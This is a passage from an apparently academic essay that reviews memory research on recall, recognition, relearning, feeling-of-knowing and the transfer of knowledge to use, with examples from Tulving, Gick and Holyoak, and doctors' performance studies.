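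Words can also return without a new cue from the experimenter. Koriat (2000), in *Control Processes in Remembering*, describes a 1967 study in which Tulving had people study a list once and then try to recall it three times in a row. The number of words recalled was nearly constant, but only about half the words appeared in all three attempts. A person might miss a word the first time and produce it the second, which would be impossible without further study if the word had disappeared from memory. Koriat also reports a study in which people spent an hour a day trying to name schoolmates they had graduated with 4 to 19 years earlier. They were still recalling new names after ten hours. Unless those names were lucky guesses, they had been stored from the start.

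Repeated recall complicates the idea of an elicitation condition because a person's cues can change while the experimenter's question stays the same. Each word she recalls can remind her of others. A single failure therefore doesn't establish what she can recall in response to that question, and a realistic access table would need to give probabilities of recall.

### Why a cue works for one person and not another

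The category names had been part of what the students heard, which may be why the names worked so well. Thomson and Tulving (1970), in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, asked whether a cue helps because people generally associate it with a word or because they learned the two together. They gave each word a strong cue and a weak cue, such as "white" and "train" for BLACK. In published norms, people responded to the strong cues with the intended word 42% of the time on average, and to the weak cues 1% of the time.

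In their first experiment, 180 students each studied 24 words, either alone or with one kind of cue. They then tried to recall the words with no cue, the weak cues or the strong cues. The average numbers of words recalled were:

| Cue at the test | Words studied alone | Words studied with weak cues | Words studied with strong cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Weak | 11.1 | 15.7 | 9.2 |
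| Strong | 19.0 | 13.9 | 20.2 |

The weak cues helped only the students who had studied with them. Studying the words with weak cues rather than alone raised recall on the weak-cue test from 11.1 to 15.7, but lowered it on the strong-cue test from 19.0 to 13.9. If memories differed only in strength, the group with stronger memories would have recalled more on both tests.

Thomson and Tulving explained such results with the encoding specificity hypothesis, which holds that a cue helps someone retrieve a word only if she stored the word in relation to that cue when she learned it. On a strict reading, "white" should be useless to someone who learned BLACK with "train". But in the table, students who had studied with weak cues recalled 13.9 words when given strong cues and 10.7 when given none. Thomson and Tulving suggested that some students had ignored the weak cues and learned the words in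 their own way.

They tested this explanation in a second experiment, in which participants first got used to relying on weak cues. Over two lists with the same weak cues at study and test, participants recalled an average of 18.3 of 24 words. When two groups later studied a list with weak cues but unexpectedly received strong cues at the test, they averaged only 5.4 and 5.5 words, no better than the 7.1 averaged by a group with no cues. Strong cues still helped people who had studied the words alone, raising their recall from about 11 words to more than 16.

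The unexpected change might have confused people, so in a third experiment Thomson and Tulving mixed old and new cues in one test and told people which were which. People recalled 73% of the words when they had the same weak cues at learning and testing, but 33% when strong cues replaced the weak ones at testing. When weak cues replaced strong ones, they recalled only 3%. Thomson and Tulving could not explain why this figure was so low, given that people in the same condition of the first experiment had recalled 9.2 words out of 24. They conceded that the difference between the two kinds of switch fits the rival theory, that cues work through long-standing associations, somewhat better than their own.

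Encoding specificity can easily become circular. Whenever a cue works, defenders of the hypothesis can say that the person must have connected it with the word while learning, and Thomson and Tulving explained their first experiment this way. Their second experiment made the hypothesis testable by changing what people were likely to attend to, and the predicted drop followed. The evidence still doesn't establish that a cue works *only* if the person stored it with the word, but it does show that how someone learned a word can matter more than how closely the cue and the word are associated in general.

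In the studies that Koriat reviews, a cue could also be a place or a state of mind. Divers recalled words better in the setting where they had learned them, whether underwater or on land. In another experiment, imagining the room where they had studied helped people almost as much as going back to it. People also remembered what they had learned while drunk better when they were drunk again than when they were sober. Drunkenness therefore doesn't always make knowledge inaccessible, though Aristotle's example might suggest that it does.

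These findings suggest one reason someone might recall a safety rule in an exam but not in a kitchen fire. If she learned the rule as the answer to a question, she stored the question with it, but not flames and smoke. However, most of this evidence comes from experiments with word lists, and people in a real fire have to notice that they need a rule as well as recall it.

### Recalling what one fails to recognise

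Recognition is usually easier than recall, but it is not simply a more sensitive test of the same thing, because people can fail to recognise words that they can recall. Tulving (1968) found this in *When is recall higher than recognition?*. Sixteen psychology students learned 48 pairs of words, such as TOOTH and ACHE or AIR and PORT, until they could give every second word in response to the first on two consecutive rounds. They then had unlimited time to tick those second words on a sheet of 96 words. On average, they missed 4.6 of the 48, all of which they had been able to recall.

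To keep guessing from distorting the result, Tulving gave half the students different second words, so that AIR went with CRAFT instead of PORT. The sheet contained the second words from both lists, so each word was correct for half the students and wrong for the other half. Students could not do well by ticking words that merely looked likely. They ticked fewer than one wrong word each on average. That rules out wild guessing, but they may have left some words unticked because they weren't certain.

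Tulving attributed the misses to a difference in cues, with AIR being a better cue for PORT than PORT by itself. He argued that recall cannot exceed recognition when both tests provide the same cues, but can when the recall cue is better. Koriat describes a related finding from a 1973 study by Tulving and Thomson. People who had learned "cold" with the cue "ground" sometimes came up with "cold" in response to "hot" but failed to recognise it as a word from the list.

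These experiments show that the difficulty of a memory test depends on its cues, and that a person can recall more words than they recognise. But recognising a word here meant remembering that it had been on a list, and the student who failed to tick PORT still knew what a port was. The results therefore don't show that someone who can state the rule about burning oil might fail to recognise it as true.

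### What relearning reveals

Someone who can neither recall nor recognise an item may still learn it faster the second time. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used this effect in *Memory* (1885) to measure what people retain. If someone needs *L* trials to learn a list and later needs *R* trials to relearn it, the saving is (*L* − *R*) / *L*. For example, needing 10 trials at first and 4 later is a saving of 60%.

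Part of this saving may come from general practice at learning lists. Suppose she relearns the old list in 4 trials, and on the same day needs 8 to learn a new list of equal difficulty. Practice then explains 2 of the 6 trials she saved. Compared with the new list, her saving on the old one is (8 − 4) / 8 = 50%. Researchers therefore need to compare old and new material on the same occasion.

In the 1970s, Thomas Nelson developed a method for separating storage from recall. *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures* (Groninger and Groninger, 1980) describes and extends it. People learn pairs that each consist of a number and a noun. Weeks later, the researcher identifies the pairs they can no longer recall, then has them relearn some of these unchanged and the rest with the numbers and nouns shuffled into new pairs. The numbers and nouns are equally familiar in both cases,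 and practice should help equally with both. If people relearn the unchanged pairs better, they must have retained something about which noun went with which number. In 1978 Nelson found this advantage, called savings, even for pairs that people had neither recalled nor recognised.

Groninger and Groninger noticed that his comparison may have favoured savings over recognition, because his participants had learned to recall the pairs and he also measured their savings with a recall test. Groninger and Groninger instead had 35 students learn 20 pairs by choosing the right noun from five. When the students returned two, three or four weeks later, they recalled fewer than 20% of the pairs. They then had one more study session and a recall test with eight seconds for each answer. Of the pairs they had neither recalled nor recognised, they now recalled 38.3% of those that returned unchanged and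 25.3% of those that were shuffled. The difference was larger for pairs they had recognised but not recalled, at 60% and 27.3%.

This pattern fits the idea that knowing comes in degrees. A strong trace might support recall, a weaker one only recognition, and a very weak one only faster relearning. Groninger and Groninger propose that memories can be too weak to retrieve but become retrievable with further study. They also consider another explanation, in which a student linked 49 with "money" by thinking of the gold rush of 1849, then lost that link. Seeing 49 and "money" together again could bring it back. Relearning would then have restored a route to the answer, as well as or instead of strengthening a weak trace.

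Two features of the experiment also make the figures less certain. Shuffled pairs may have been unusually hard to learn because a number such as 17 still faintly suggested its old noun. This would make the savings look larger, though it would also show that some of the old link remained. In the recognition test, students matched 20 numbers with 20 nouns on a sheet. Groninger and Groninger chose this format to avoid teaching the correct pairs again, but students might have recognised more of them on an easier test.

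Psychologists always infer storage from behaviour. Even researchers who reactivate memory traces in mice judge the result by what the animals do. Success after a new cue or a brief relearning session is good evidence that something remained in memory, if the researcher has ruled out guessing and practice.

### Storage strength and retrieval strength

In 1992 Robert and Elizabeth Bjork proposed describing each memory with two strengths. Storage strength is roughly how well someone has learned an item, as Psychology in Action explains. Retrieval strength is how easily she can recall it at the moment, according to The Learning Scientists' *Retrieval Strength Vs. Storage Strength*. The Bjork Lab gives the example of people who can no longer recall the address of the house where they grew up. They learned it well, so its storage strength is high, but its retrieval strength is now low. By contrast,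 a hotel guest may easily recall her room number this morning even though she has barely learned it.

The Bjorks called their account the new theory of disuse, after Edward Thorndike's idea that memories decay when people do not use them. They argued that a memory becomes harder to retrieve because people learn and practise other things, not simply because time passes. Matuschak objects in *Loss of retrieval strength may be a function of competition* that their 1992 chapter asserts this without evidence. Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994) later provided some support, finding that recalling some of the items associated with a cue makes the others harder to recall. They thought this happens at least partly because the mind suppresses competing items during retrieval. Recalling an item also makes it easier to recall again, and *Retrieval Practice and the Maintenance of Knowledge* (Bjork, 1988)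 recommends practising retrieval at increasing intervals.

Separating storage strength from retrieval strength is useful only if it predicts something that a single strength would not. The Bjorks' theory allows the hotel room number to be easier to recall than the childhood address today but harder later, even if the guest uses neither again, because the address has more storage strength and should lose retrieval strength more slowly. If a single strength alone determined both how easy a memory is to recall now and how fast it fades, this order should never reverse.

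There is evidence for reversals of this kind. Soon after learning a series of items, people recall the most recent ones most easily, but later they recall the earlier ones more easily. *Recency and Recovery in Human Memory* (Bjork, 2001) reports that this happens with many kinds of material, over many timescales and in several species. This shift counts against the simple version of the one-strength theory, but a single strength that fades more slowly as a memory gets older could also explain it. The second quantity would then be the memory's age rather than how well the person learned it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare memories that are equally old and equally easy to recall now, but that people have practised by different amounts.

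Studies of training also suggest that current performance can understate or overstate lasting learning. According to *Science Behind Learning* (2024), people practising motor skills kept learning while fatigue lowered their performance. In other experiments, people improved greatly during practice but showed little learning when researchers tested them later or in another setting. A teacher who sees only today's scores could therefore misjudge what students will remember next month.

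Retrieval strength is a matter of degree, but it is otherwise close to what Tulving and Pearlstone meant by accessibility. Storage strength corresponds less closely to availability, because two facts can both be available even though a person has learned one far better than the other. In the Bjorks' theory, the same memory has both strengths, so the theory does not require two stores or two kinds of knowledge. It falls between the view that knowing is a single scale and the view that storage and recall are separate states.

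### What the feeling of knowing detects

People sometimes feel certain that they know a word they cannot produce. If that feeling came directly from the stored word, it could be used to detect stored information without recall. Roger Brown and David McNeill published the classic study of this tip-of-the-tongue state in 1966. According to *How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993), people reported any partial information they had about the missing word. Brown and McNeill then revealed the word they had in mind and asked whether it was the one the person had been looking for. If it was not, and the person could later recall the right word, they checked her partial information against that word instead.

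J. T. Hart began studying the broader feeling of knowing in 1965. People who could not recall an answer judged whether they would recognise it, and then took a recognition test. Their judgements were better than chance, and many later studies confirmed this. *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984) extended the method by comparing the judgements with relearning as well as recognition. Hart thought that an internal monitor could detect whether an item was in memory even when the person could not retrieve it. Koriat compares this idea to a computer directory, which lists the files on a disk without opening them.

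Koriat argued that people judge whether they know an answer by trying to recall it and noticing how much comes to mind and how easily, without a separate monitor that checks whether the answer is stored. They feel that they know the answer when many clues come to mind, whether the clues are right or wrong. The feeling is usually accurate because what comes to mind is usually right.

Koriat asked 30 students to memorise four-letter strings such as FKDR. After an 18-second distracting task, they reported as many letters as they could. He discouraged guessing by giving a point for each correct letter, but no points if any letter was wrong. The students then estimated their chance of recognising the string among eight options. Their average estimate rose from about 18% when they had reported no letters to about 88% when they had reported four.

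Wrong letters also raised these estimates. When Koriat compared cases with the same number of correct letters, more wrong letters went with higher estimates in 19 of 20 comparisons, although recognition generally got worse. In two cases, students reported the whole string from the previous trial instead of the current one, and their average estimate was 90%. Most estimates were still useful, because about 89% of the letters students reported were correct.

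Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, found similar results with general-knowledge questions. He asked 36 students 95 questions, including many that tend to bring a wrong answer to mind. For example, 14 students answered a question about the first Roman emperor, but none correctly named Augustus. After trying to answer each question, students estimated their chance of choosing the right answer from four options. Koriat used gamma, a correlation where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, to measure how well these estimates predicted success. Gamma was 0.69 for questions that mostly drew correct answers but −0.05 for those that mostly drew wrong ones. When students were most confident on the misleading questions, they put their chance of success at 94% on average but chose correctly only 30.5% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

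Even students who gave no answer felt more confident about questions that other students tended to answer. Koriat found this when he compared sets of questions whose answers were equally likely to be right, although the students were not reliably better at recognising the answers to the questions they felt more confident about. These questions had probably brought to mind fragments that the students could not turn into an answer. If so, people's confidence reflects what is accessible to them and is not independent evidence of what else they have stored.

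One finding seems to favour Hart's monitor. Students gave higher estimates after correct answers (95%) than after wrong ones (84%), so they could partly tell them apart. Koriat suggests that correct answers came to mind more easily and that students relied on this ease. His earlier experiment found that people retrieved correct information faster and felt more confident when information came quickly. Other researchers think that familiarity with the question also matters. Showing people parts of a question beforehand can make them more confident of knowing the answer, but showing them the answer beforehand does not. This would be strange if their confidence came from a monitor that detects the stored answer.

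## Experiments and assessments of whether people use what they can recall

Participants in a memory experiment know that they are supposed to remember something, but a person who sees oil catch fire has to notice for herself that a rule she once learned applies. Teachers have long complained that people who can recite a rule often fail to notice when to use it.

### Inert knowledge

The English mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead warned teachers against "inert ideas" in an essay that The New Republic published in April 1929. He meant ideas that a pupil takes in without using them, testing them or combining them in new ways. He wrote that a teacher with a textbook and good discipline can get a class to solve quadratic equations, but he asked what the point was. The traditional answer was that the mind is a tool that one sharpens first and uses later. Whitehead thought this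 one of the most dangerous ideas in the theory of education, because a mind is always active and cannot postpone its life until someone has sharpened it.

Whitehead's definition concerns how a pupil receives an idea. Psychologists now call knowledge "inert" when a person seems to have it but does not use it to solve problems. *Inert Knowledge* (Renkl et al., 1996) describes several explanations. Some researchers think that the knowledge is sound but the person fails to access it, for example because she does not monitor her own thinking well enough to look for what she needs. Others think that the knowledge has the wrong form, so she could not apply it even if it came to mind. Still others doubt that knowledge can be separated from the situation in which someone learned it.

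If the problem is access, the reciter from the kitchen example already has everything the cook has and only needs a better way to retrieve it, but if the problem is the form of the knowledge, the reciter still has to acquire something the cook has.

### The fortress and the tumour

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) used a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has rays that can destroy a patient's inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour will also kill the healthy tissue they pass through, while weaker rays harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that together they destroy it without harming the tissue around it.

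Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined, and any large force will set off the mines. The general divides his army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive together. The medical problem can be solved in the same way.

In one experiment, students read the story, summarised it and then tried the medical problem. They could look back at the story and were told that it might give them some hints. Of these 47 students, 76% suggested aiming rays from different directions, compared with 8% of 50 students who had no story.

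In another experiment, Gick and Holyoak presented the first part as a memory test. Students memorised and wrote out three stories. The general's story came second, between one about wine merchants and one about twins who cheat in a race. After a short break, the students received the medical problem. Half of them read in their booklets that one of the earlier stories might contain a hint, while the rest had to think of using the general's story without help. A further experiment used only the general's story and held back the hint until students had tried the problem.

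| What students had done before the problem | Told that a story might help? | Number of students | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read no story | – | 50 | 8% |
| Read the general's story and kept it at hand | Yes | 47 | 76% |
| Memorised three stories | Yes | 12 | 92% |
| Memorised three stories | No | 15 | 20% |
| Memorised the general's story only | No | 17 | 41% |

The two groups that memorised three stories remembered the general's story equally well. Gick and Holyoak divided it into 43 statements, and students recalled an average of 32.1 if they later got the hint and 33.5 if they did not. Even the figure of 20% probably exaggerates unprompted use, because two of the three students it represents gave incomplete solutions and said they had not thought of using the stories. These groups were small, but Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective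 memory* and again found that students with a hint did significantly better.

The story and the problem also have little in common on the surface, which makes this a hard test. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in statistics and computer programming often use one example problem to solve another, but that people do this much less when the two problems come from different fields and look different. The low rates therefore do not measure how often people overlook a rule in the kind of situation it was written for.

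### What a hint changes

The effect of the hint suggests that applied knowledge may just be recall in response to a different cue. The hint did not mention rays, tumours or dividing anything, so students who solved the problem after hearing it must already have had the information they needed. The same was true of Tulving and Pearlstone's students when a category name brought back a word. On this view, a burning pan is another cue, and a person who forgets to use the lid has failed to recall the rule in response to flames.

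In 1983 Greg Perfetto, John Bransford and Jeffery Franks tested this with simpler material in *Constraints on Access in a Problem Solving Context*. Participants rated the truth of sentences, such as one saying that a minister marries several people each week. Later they tried to explain how a man could legally marry twenty women from one town, all of them still alive and none of them divorced. Participants did much better if the experimenters told them that the earlier sentences were relevant. Those who weren't told did little better than people who had never seen the sentences. Each sentence came close to stating the answer, so participants didn't need to work out an analogy like the one between armies and rays.

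If the problem is access, then access should also depend on how people first learned the clue, as it did when Thomson and Tulving paired BLACK with "train". In *Memory access*, Adams, Kasserman and colleagues (1988) found that people used clues without prompting more often when they had learned them in a way that resembled solving a problem, rather than simply as facts. For example, someone might hear of a man who marries several people every week, be puzzled for a moment, and then learn that he is a minister.

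Edward Bowden suggested in 1985 that people failed mainly because they had too little time to search their memories. As *Encoding and Retrieval Processes* reports, Brian Ross and colleagues replied that extra time may instead let participants work out the experiment's purpose. Once participants suspect that the earlier sentences are there for a reason, they have in effect given themselves the hint. The same explanation may apply to any laboratory study in which people use earlier material without being told to.

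These findings support the view that noticing relevance is a kind of recall, but a hint probably does more than supply a cue. It narrows the search. With three stories in mind, a student can try each in turn, but Gick and Holyoak acknowledge that this would be impractical in everyday life, where almost anything in memory might be useful. The hint may also lead people to think about the story differently. Someone who expects a memory test concentrates on wording and detail, and may work out the general principle only when she hears that the story could help her. In that case, her earlier failure was partly a failure of understanding.

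Gick and Holyoak also tested 20 students who started on the medical problem before reading the general's story. They worked on the problem for ten minutes, then read the story and wrote it out from memory as a supposedly separate task, and then returned to the problem. Two had solved it before they read the story. Of the other 18, only seven solved it on their return. Six more succeeded when the experimenters told them to use the story. Those six had already recalled it in writing but had missed its connection with the tumour.

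Bauernschmidt compares the unprompted use of an analogy to prospective memory, which is remembering to do something one intended to do, such as giving a colleague a message when they appear. A person can state the message when asked but still let the colleague walk past. The comparison helps separate the content of a memory from the occasion on which it should come to mind.

The hint argument shows that many people who fail to use information have kept it in a usable form, so there is no need to suppose that a successful problem-solver has a second copy. But it doesn't show that recall amounts to applied knowledge, because people with applied knowledge recognize that the information is relevant without a hint. A doctor who thinks of a rare disease only when a colleague says "remember last month's lecture" has recall but not applied knowledge, and might miss the diagnosis if the colleague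 weren't there.

Some kinds of learning make the hint less necessary. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, first tried to help students learn from a single story by having them summarise it, stating its principle or adding a diagram. None of these methods helped much, and students who had read the principle in plain words still tended not to apply it. Two different stories with the same solution worked better, especially for students who could describe what the stories had in common. According to Catrambone and Holyoak, students who gave better descriptions solved the medical problem more often both before and after a hint. Ordinary cueing would explain their advantage before the hint, but their advantage after it suggests that they also understood the principle better.

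### Failures with the information in view

Many people fail to apply information even when it is in front of them and they know it is relevant, so applied knowledge is not just recall prompted by a different cue. In the two groups that read only the general's story, 9 of 37 students never found the solution, even after the experimenters told them to use the story.

Students also often failed to apply solutions they had thought of themselves. Gick and Holyoak gave 45 students only the first half of the story and asked how the general might take the fortress. Twenty-two suggested sending small groups down different roads. The students then tried the medical problem, with instructions to use their earlier answers if they could and permission to look back at them. Only nine of the 22 (41%) applied the idea. Most had written several suggestions, and some may not have considered each one. Ten of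 the 22 had also left out the need for the groups to arrive together or had added a pause to regroup, which rays cannot do. But four of those ten still succeeded, so the missing detail does not explain the failures.

A relevant idea can also lead people to a bad solution. Of the 24 students who had the general send groups one after another down a single road, ten suggested spreading the rays over time, compared with three of the other 21. This does not help, because the rays still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. Students had been asked to write down every idea, so they may not have thought this one would work. A tester who counts only whether people use earlier information would still score it as a success.

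Novick and Holyoak (1991) identified a further step, adaptation. To solve one arithmetic problem by following another, a student must retrieve the earlier problem, match its parts to the new one and then adjust the method to fit. They found that some students failed at the last step even when they knew which parts corresponded. Reminding such a student of the earlier problem or telling her to use it cannot help much, because she is already trying to, but a lesson in the method might.

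In the Moses illusion, a different kind of failure, people overlook an error they know enough to catch. In *From Words to Meaning* (1981), Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most people answered "two", although in the Bible the ark belongs to Noah. Erickson and Mattson checked afterwards whether participants knew this, so ignorance could not explain the result. Participants read the questions aloud, so they are unlikely to have skipped the name, and they knew that some questions might contain a mistake. The wrong name had to resemble the right one, so people would be unlikely to overlook "Nixon" in the same place.

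Lynne Reder and Gail Kusbit tested several explanations in *Locus of the Moses Illusion* (1991), including the possibility that people notice the slip and politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. They told some participants to report faulty questions instead of answering them as intended, but these participants still missed many. Studying the correct facts beforehand did not remove the illusion either. Reder and Kusbit concluded that people only roughly compare a question with what they remember, and accept it if the match is close enough. Moses is a close enough match for Noah because both are biblical figures connected with water.

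A person has to draw on the story of Noah's ark to answer "two", so it is hard to say that they failed to reach that part of memory, although Noah's name may not have come to mind. Someone who thinks that all such failures concern access can reply that "Who took the animals onto the ark?" would produce the right name at once, but that question contains no wrong name to catch. The illusion shows that people can have a fact in memory, receive a general warning and still not use the fact to check a sentence, but it does not show that they use a separate kind of knowledge when they do catch the error.

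### Whether practising recall carries over to use

If recall and application draw on the same information, practice at one should at least sometimes improve the other. *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning* (2018), a meta-analysis by Steven Pan and Timothy Rickard, statistically combined 192 comparisons from 122 earlier experiments with 10,382 participants. In each comparison, one group answered practice questions about some material and another reviewed it without being tested. Both groups then took a test that differed from the practice, for example one that required applying a concept when the practice had only required defining it.

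Pan and Rickard used *d*, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, to measure the advantage of practice. Overall, *d* was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.50). If scores follow a bell curve, a typical member of the practice group does better than about 66% of the other group, compared with the 50% expected if practice made no difference. The benefit extended to questions that required application or inference, and to problems in medical diagnosis. It was weakest for material that people had studied but not practised recalling, for problems based on worked examples, and when the new test swapped the question and the answer.

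Three features of the experiments strongly affected how well people did on the new test. Scores were higher when the test required the same answer people had practised giving, when practice involved explanations or broad recall instead of short answers alone, and when people had recalled a lot correctly during practice. After Pan and Rickard adjusted for the tendency of journals to publish positive findings, their models often predicted no transfer for experiments with none of the three features.

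Training on recall raised scores for application, which is difficult to reconcile with two entirely separate states. But a practised answer helps most when the new question calls for that same answer, which counts against the idea that recall practice makes a fact stronger for every purpose. Together, these results fit a body of shared information with particular routes to it. However, in most of these tests, people were told that they were being tested on what they had just learned. The tests therefore measured whether people could apply information on request, and an effect of 0.40 is little evidence of whether someone would think of it unprompted a month later.

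### How a rule becomes a habit

John R. Anderson (not the Anderson who worked with the Bjorks on forgetting) proposed in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1982) that practice changes the form of knowledge. Beginners have what he calls declarative knowledge, a set of facts such as "cover burning oil and do not use water". To act on this instruction, they have to recall it, hold it in mind and work out which object counts as the cover. They do this using the same general procedures for following instructions that they would use for a recipe or the rules of a card game.

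With practice, people acquire production rules, which connect a condition directly to an action, such as "if the goal is to stop a fire and oil is burning in a pan, slide a lid across it." Anderson describes two changes that produce these rules. In one, the content of a fact becomes part of the rule, so the person no longer has to retrieve the fact. In the other, several rules that usually run in sequence merge into one, so that finding the lid and sliding it over the pan become a single step. Further practice strengthens the rules that work and makes them more selective. The distinction between stored facts and production rules resembles Ryle's between knowing that and knowing how, but Anderson offers it as an account of a mechanism.

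Anderson's account predicts that people will get faster with practice, and that the gains will shrink as practice continues. Researchers often describe such gains with a power law, *T* = *aN*<sup>−*b*</sup>, where *T* is the time needed on attempt *N*. If, for illustration, *a* is 12 seconds and *b* is 0.5, the first attempt takes 12 seconds, the fourth 6, the sixteenth 3 and the sixty-fourth 1.5. But Gordon Logan argued in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (1988) that each attempt leaves its own memory, and that a person with many such memories can retrieve a past solution before she has finished working out a new one. His account predicts the same kind of curve but explains expertise as fast recall, so speed alone cannot show that knowledge has changed its form.

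Anderson expects learners to talk themselves through a task at first and to stop as production rules take over. Experts may later forget the original sentence, since they no longer need it, or they may keep it alongside the rules. His account can therefore accommodate the reciter, who has the fact without the production rule, and a cook who smothers the fire but cannot say why. It can also explain milder cases resembling the patients who state a rule but do not follow it. Because the account allows all these combinations, it needs to make a riskier prediction somewhere.

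*The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (Singley and Anderson, 1989) proposes that practice at one task helps with another to the extent that the two share production rules or the facts those rules came from. Because a production rule runs only from its condition to its action, practising one use of a fact should do little to improve another. For example, practice at writing code should not make a student much better at working out what someone else's code does, even though both tasks depend on the same facts about the programming language. Nancy Pennington and colleagues tested this prediction with programming tasks in 1995 and found considerably more transfer than it predicts. They attributed the extra transfer to the facts the tasks shared. Their result is compatible with production rules, but it suggests that stated knowledge keeps contributing to skilled performance for longer than the simplest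 version of Anderson's theory implies.

### Doctors under examination and in their surgeries

Medical schools have to decide who may treat patients before psychologists have settled these questions. Miller (1990), in *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance*, arranged assessment in a pyramid with four levels: "knows", "knows how", "shows how" and "does". According to *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (2016), he thought that no single method could fully assess medical practice and that each level needed its own methods.

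NUS Medicine's *Miller's Pyramid of Assessment* gives examples for the lower levels. A multiple-choice examination in basic science tests whether a student "knows", although strictly it tests recognition, since the right answer is on the page. Asking her to draw up an initial plan from a written description of a patient tests whether she "knows how". To test whether she "shows how", examiners have her demonstrate her skills, for instance on an actor playing a patient. The top level, "does", covers how she acts at work when no test has been announced. Only this level requires applied knowledge in the full sense, and *Entrustment Decision Making* (2021) notes that it was still largely unexplored when Miller wrote.

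*Competence and performance* (1990), a review of 18 studies, proposed a distinction between what a doctor can do and what she does from day to day. Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues (1991) then compared the two in the Netherlands in *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?*. They trained people to play patients with a tension headache, acute diarrhoea, shoulder pain or diabetes, and sent them to general practitioners during normal surgery hours. The doctors had agreed to such visits at least a year earlier but did not know when they would happen, and they detected none of the 156 visits. Five months after the visits, 34 of the doctors came to the medical school and saw the same four cases, played by different people. This time they knew it was a test, had no time pressure and were asked to do their best.

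The actors recorded what each doctor did, using Dutch national standards that class actions as obligatory, intermediate or superfluous. The averages for all four cases together were:

| | In the surgery | Under examination |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 54.7 | 81.8 |
| Obligatory actions, out of 68 | 37.1 | 49.1 |
| Superfluous actions | 9.1 | 20.3 |
| Total time in minutes | 38.7 | 55.6 |

The doctors omitted an average of about 31 obligatory actions in the surgery and 19 in an examination, so they could perform about 12 of the actions they had left out at work. An inspector who saw only the surgery visits might have sent them on a course to learn things they already knew.

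Time explains much of the difference. The examination took 44% longer and contained 50% more actions, so the doctors worked at nearly the same pace in both places, performing about 0.96 obligatory actions per minute in the surgery and 0.88 under examination. A doctor with a full waiting room may remember a question about family history and decide not to ask it. Doctors clearly made this kind of choice in the diabetes case, where they met only 34% of the obligatory standard in the surgery and explained that they normally spread the care of a chronic illness over several visits. The Cambridge Model, a later scheme by Rethans et al., accordingly treats performance as depending on competence, personal influences such as health, and practical ones such as the time available.

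The doctors who did best in one setting did not tend to do best in the other. The correlation between their total scores was −0.04, and for obligatory actions alone it was 0.00. If knowledge lay on a single scale, average scores could still differ because the surgery was the harder test, but the same doctors should tend to do best in both settings. Rethans and colleagues concluded that competence and performance are distinct.

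Rethans and colleagues found a higher correlation, 0.45, for a combined score that divided efficiency, the share of a doctor's actions that were obligatory, by the length of the consultations. Without the diabetes case, the correlation rose to 0.77. They concluded that examinations can predict practice if the examiners consider efficiency and time. But efficiency alone had a correlation of only 0.08, while time alone had one of 0.49. The combined score may mostly reflect that doctors who work quickly in examinations also work quickly in practice, which is weak evidence of what they know.

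The near-zero correlation is also imprecise. With 34 doctors, a correlation of −0.04 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.37 to 0.30. Chance variation in the scores would also push the correlation towards zero. If *r* is the true correlation, and the two tests have reliabilities *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> (how far each would agree with a repetition of itself), the expected observed correlation is *r*√(*R*<sub>1</sub>*R*<sub>2</sub>). If both reliabilities were 0.4, for example, a true correlation of 0.75 would show up as 0.30, which is just within the interval. Rethans and colleagues did not correct for this effect, because the doctors faced the same cases both times. Using the same cases removes variation due to the choice of cases, but not other chance variation, such as whether a doctor was running late on the day of the visit.

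Before concluding that the surgery and the examination call on separate abilities, researchers would also need to know how well a doctor's score on one case predicts her score on another in the same setting. Arthur Elstein and colleagues found in *Medical Problem Solving* (1978) that a doctor who does well on one case may do badly on the next. If doctors' scores for headaches and sore shoulders in the surgery agree no better than their scores for headaches in the surgery and in the examination, the difference between settings is no reason to infer separate abilities. The Dutch study did not make this comparison. It also used only four cases per doctor, and only 31% of the invited doctors agreed to take part. Its results show that examination scores can be a poor guide to practice, but do not establish the reason.

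### Whether Bloom's levels are separate abilities

In 1956 the American psychologist Benjamin Bloom and his colleagues published a classification of educational aims with six levels: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. They thought each level required those below it. Their "knowledge" is mainly recall. Their "application" requires a student to pick the right principle for a new problem without being told which one to use, so it is close to applied knowledge as defined here.

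If knowledge affects application only through comprehension, the correlation between knowledge and application should equal the correlation between knowledge and comprehension multiplied by the correlation between comprehension and application. For example, if neighbouring levels correlate at 0.8, levels two steps apart should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and levels three steps apart at about 0.51. Statisticians call this pattern a simplex. If instead a single ability determines all the scores, and every test measures it equally well, every pair of levels should have the same correlation.

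In the 1960s Russell Kropp and Howard Stoker gave Florida high-school students passages on subjects such as glaciers and the Lisbon earthquake, with questions written for each of Bloom's levels. George Madaus and colleagues re-analysed the results in 1973, controlling for general ability as measured by separate tests. Many of the links between levels became weaker, which suggests that students who did well at several levels often did so because they were good at tests. In 1981 Peter Hill and Barry McGaw applied a newer statistical method to the same data and found that the simplex fitted reasonably well, but only after they removed the knowledge level.

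Recall was therefore the level that did not fit its supposed place at the bottom of the scale. This is mild evidence that remembering what a passage says differs from the other things students did with it, but it is not evidence of a separate state of knowing. A test can fit badly for other reasons, such as having questions that are too easy or too few, and any two imperfect tests of the same ability should correlate below 1.

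Unlike the cook in her kitchen, the Florida students also had a hint about which knowledge to use. Even the application questions about glaciers came just after they had read a passage about glaciers.

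## Evidence from brain injury and from memory traces in mice

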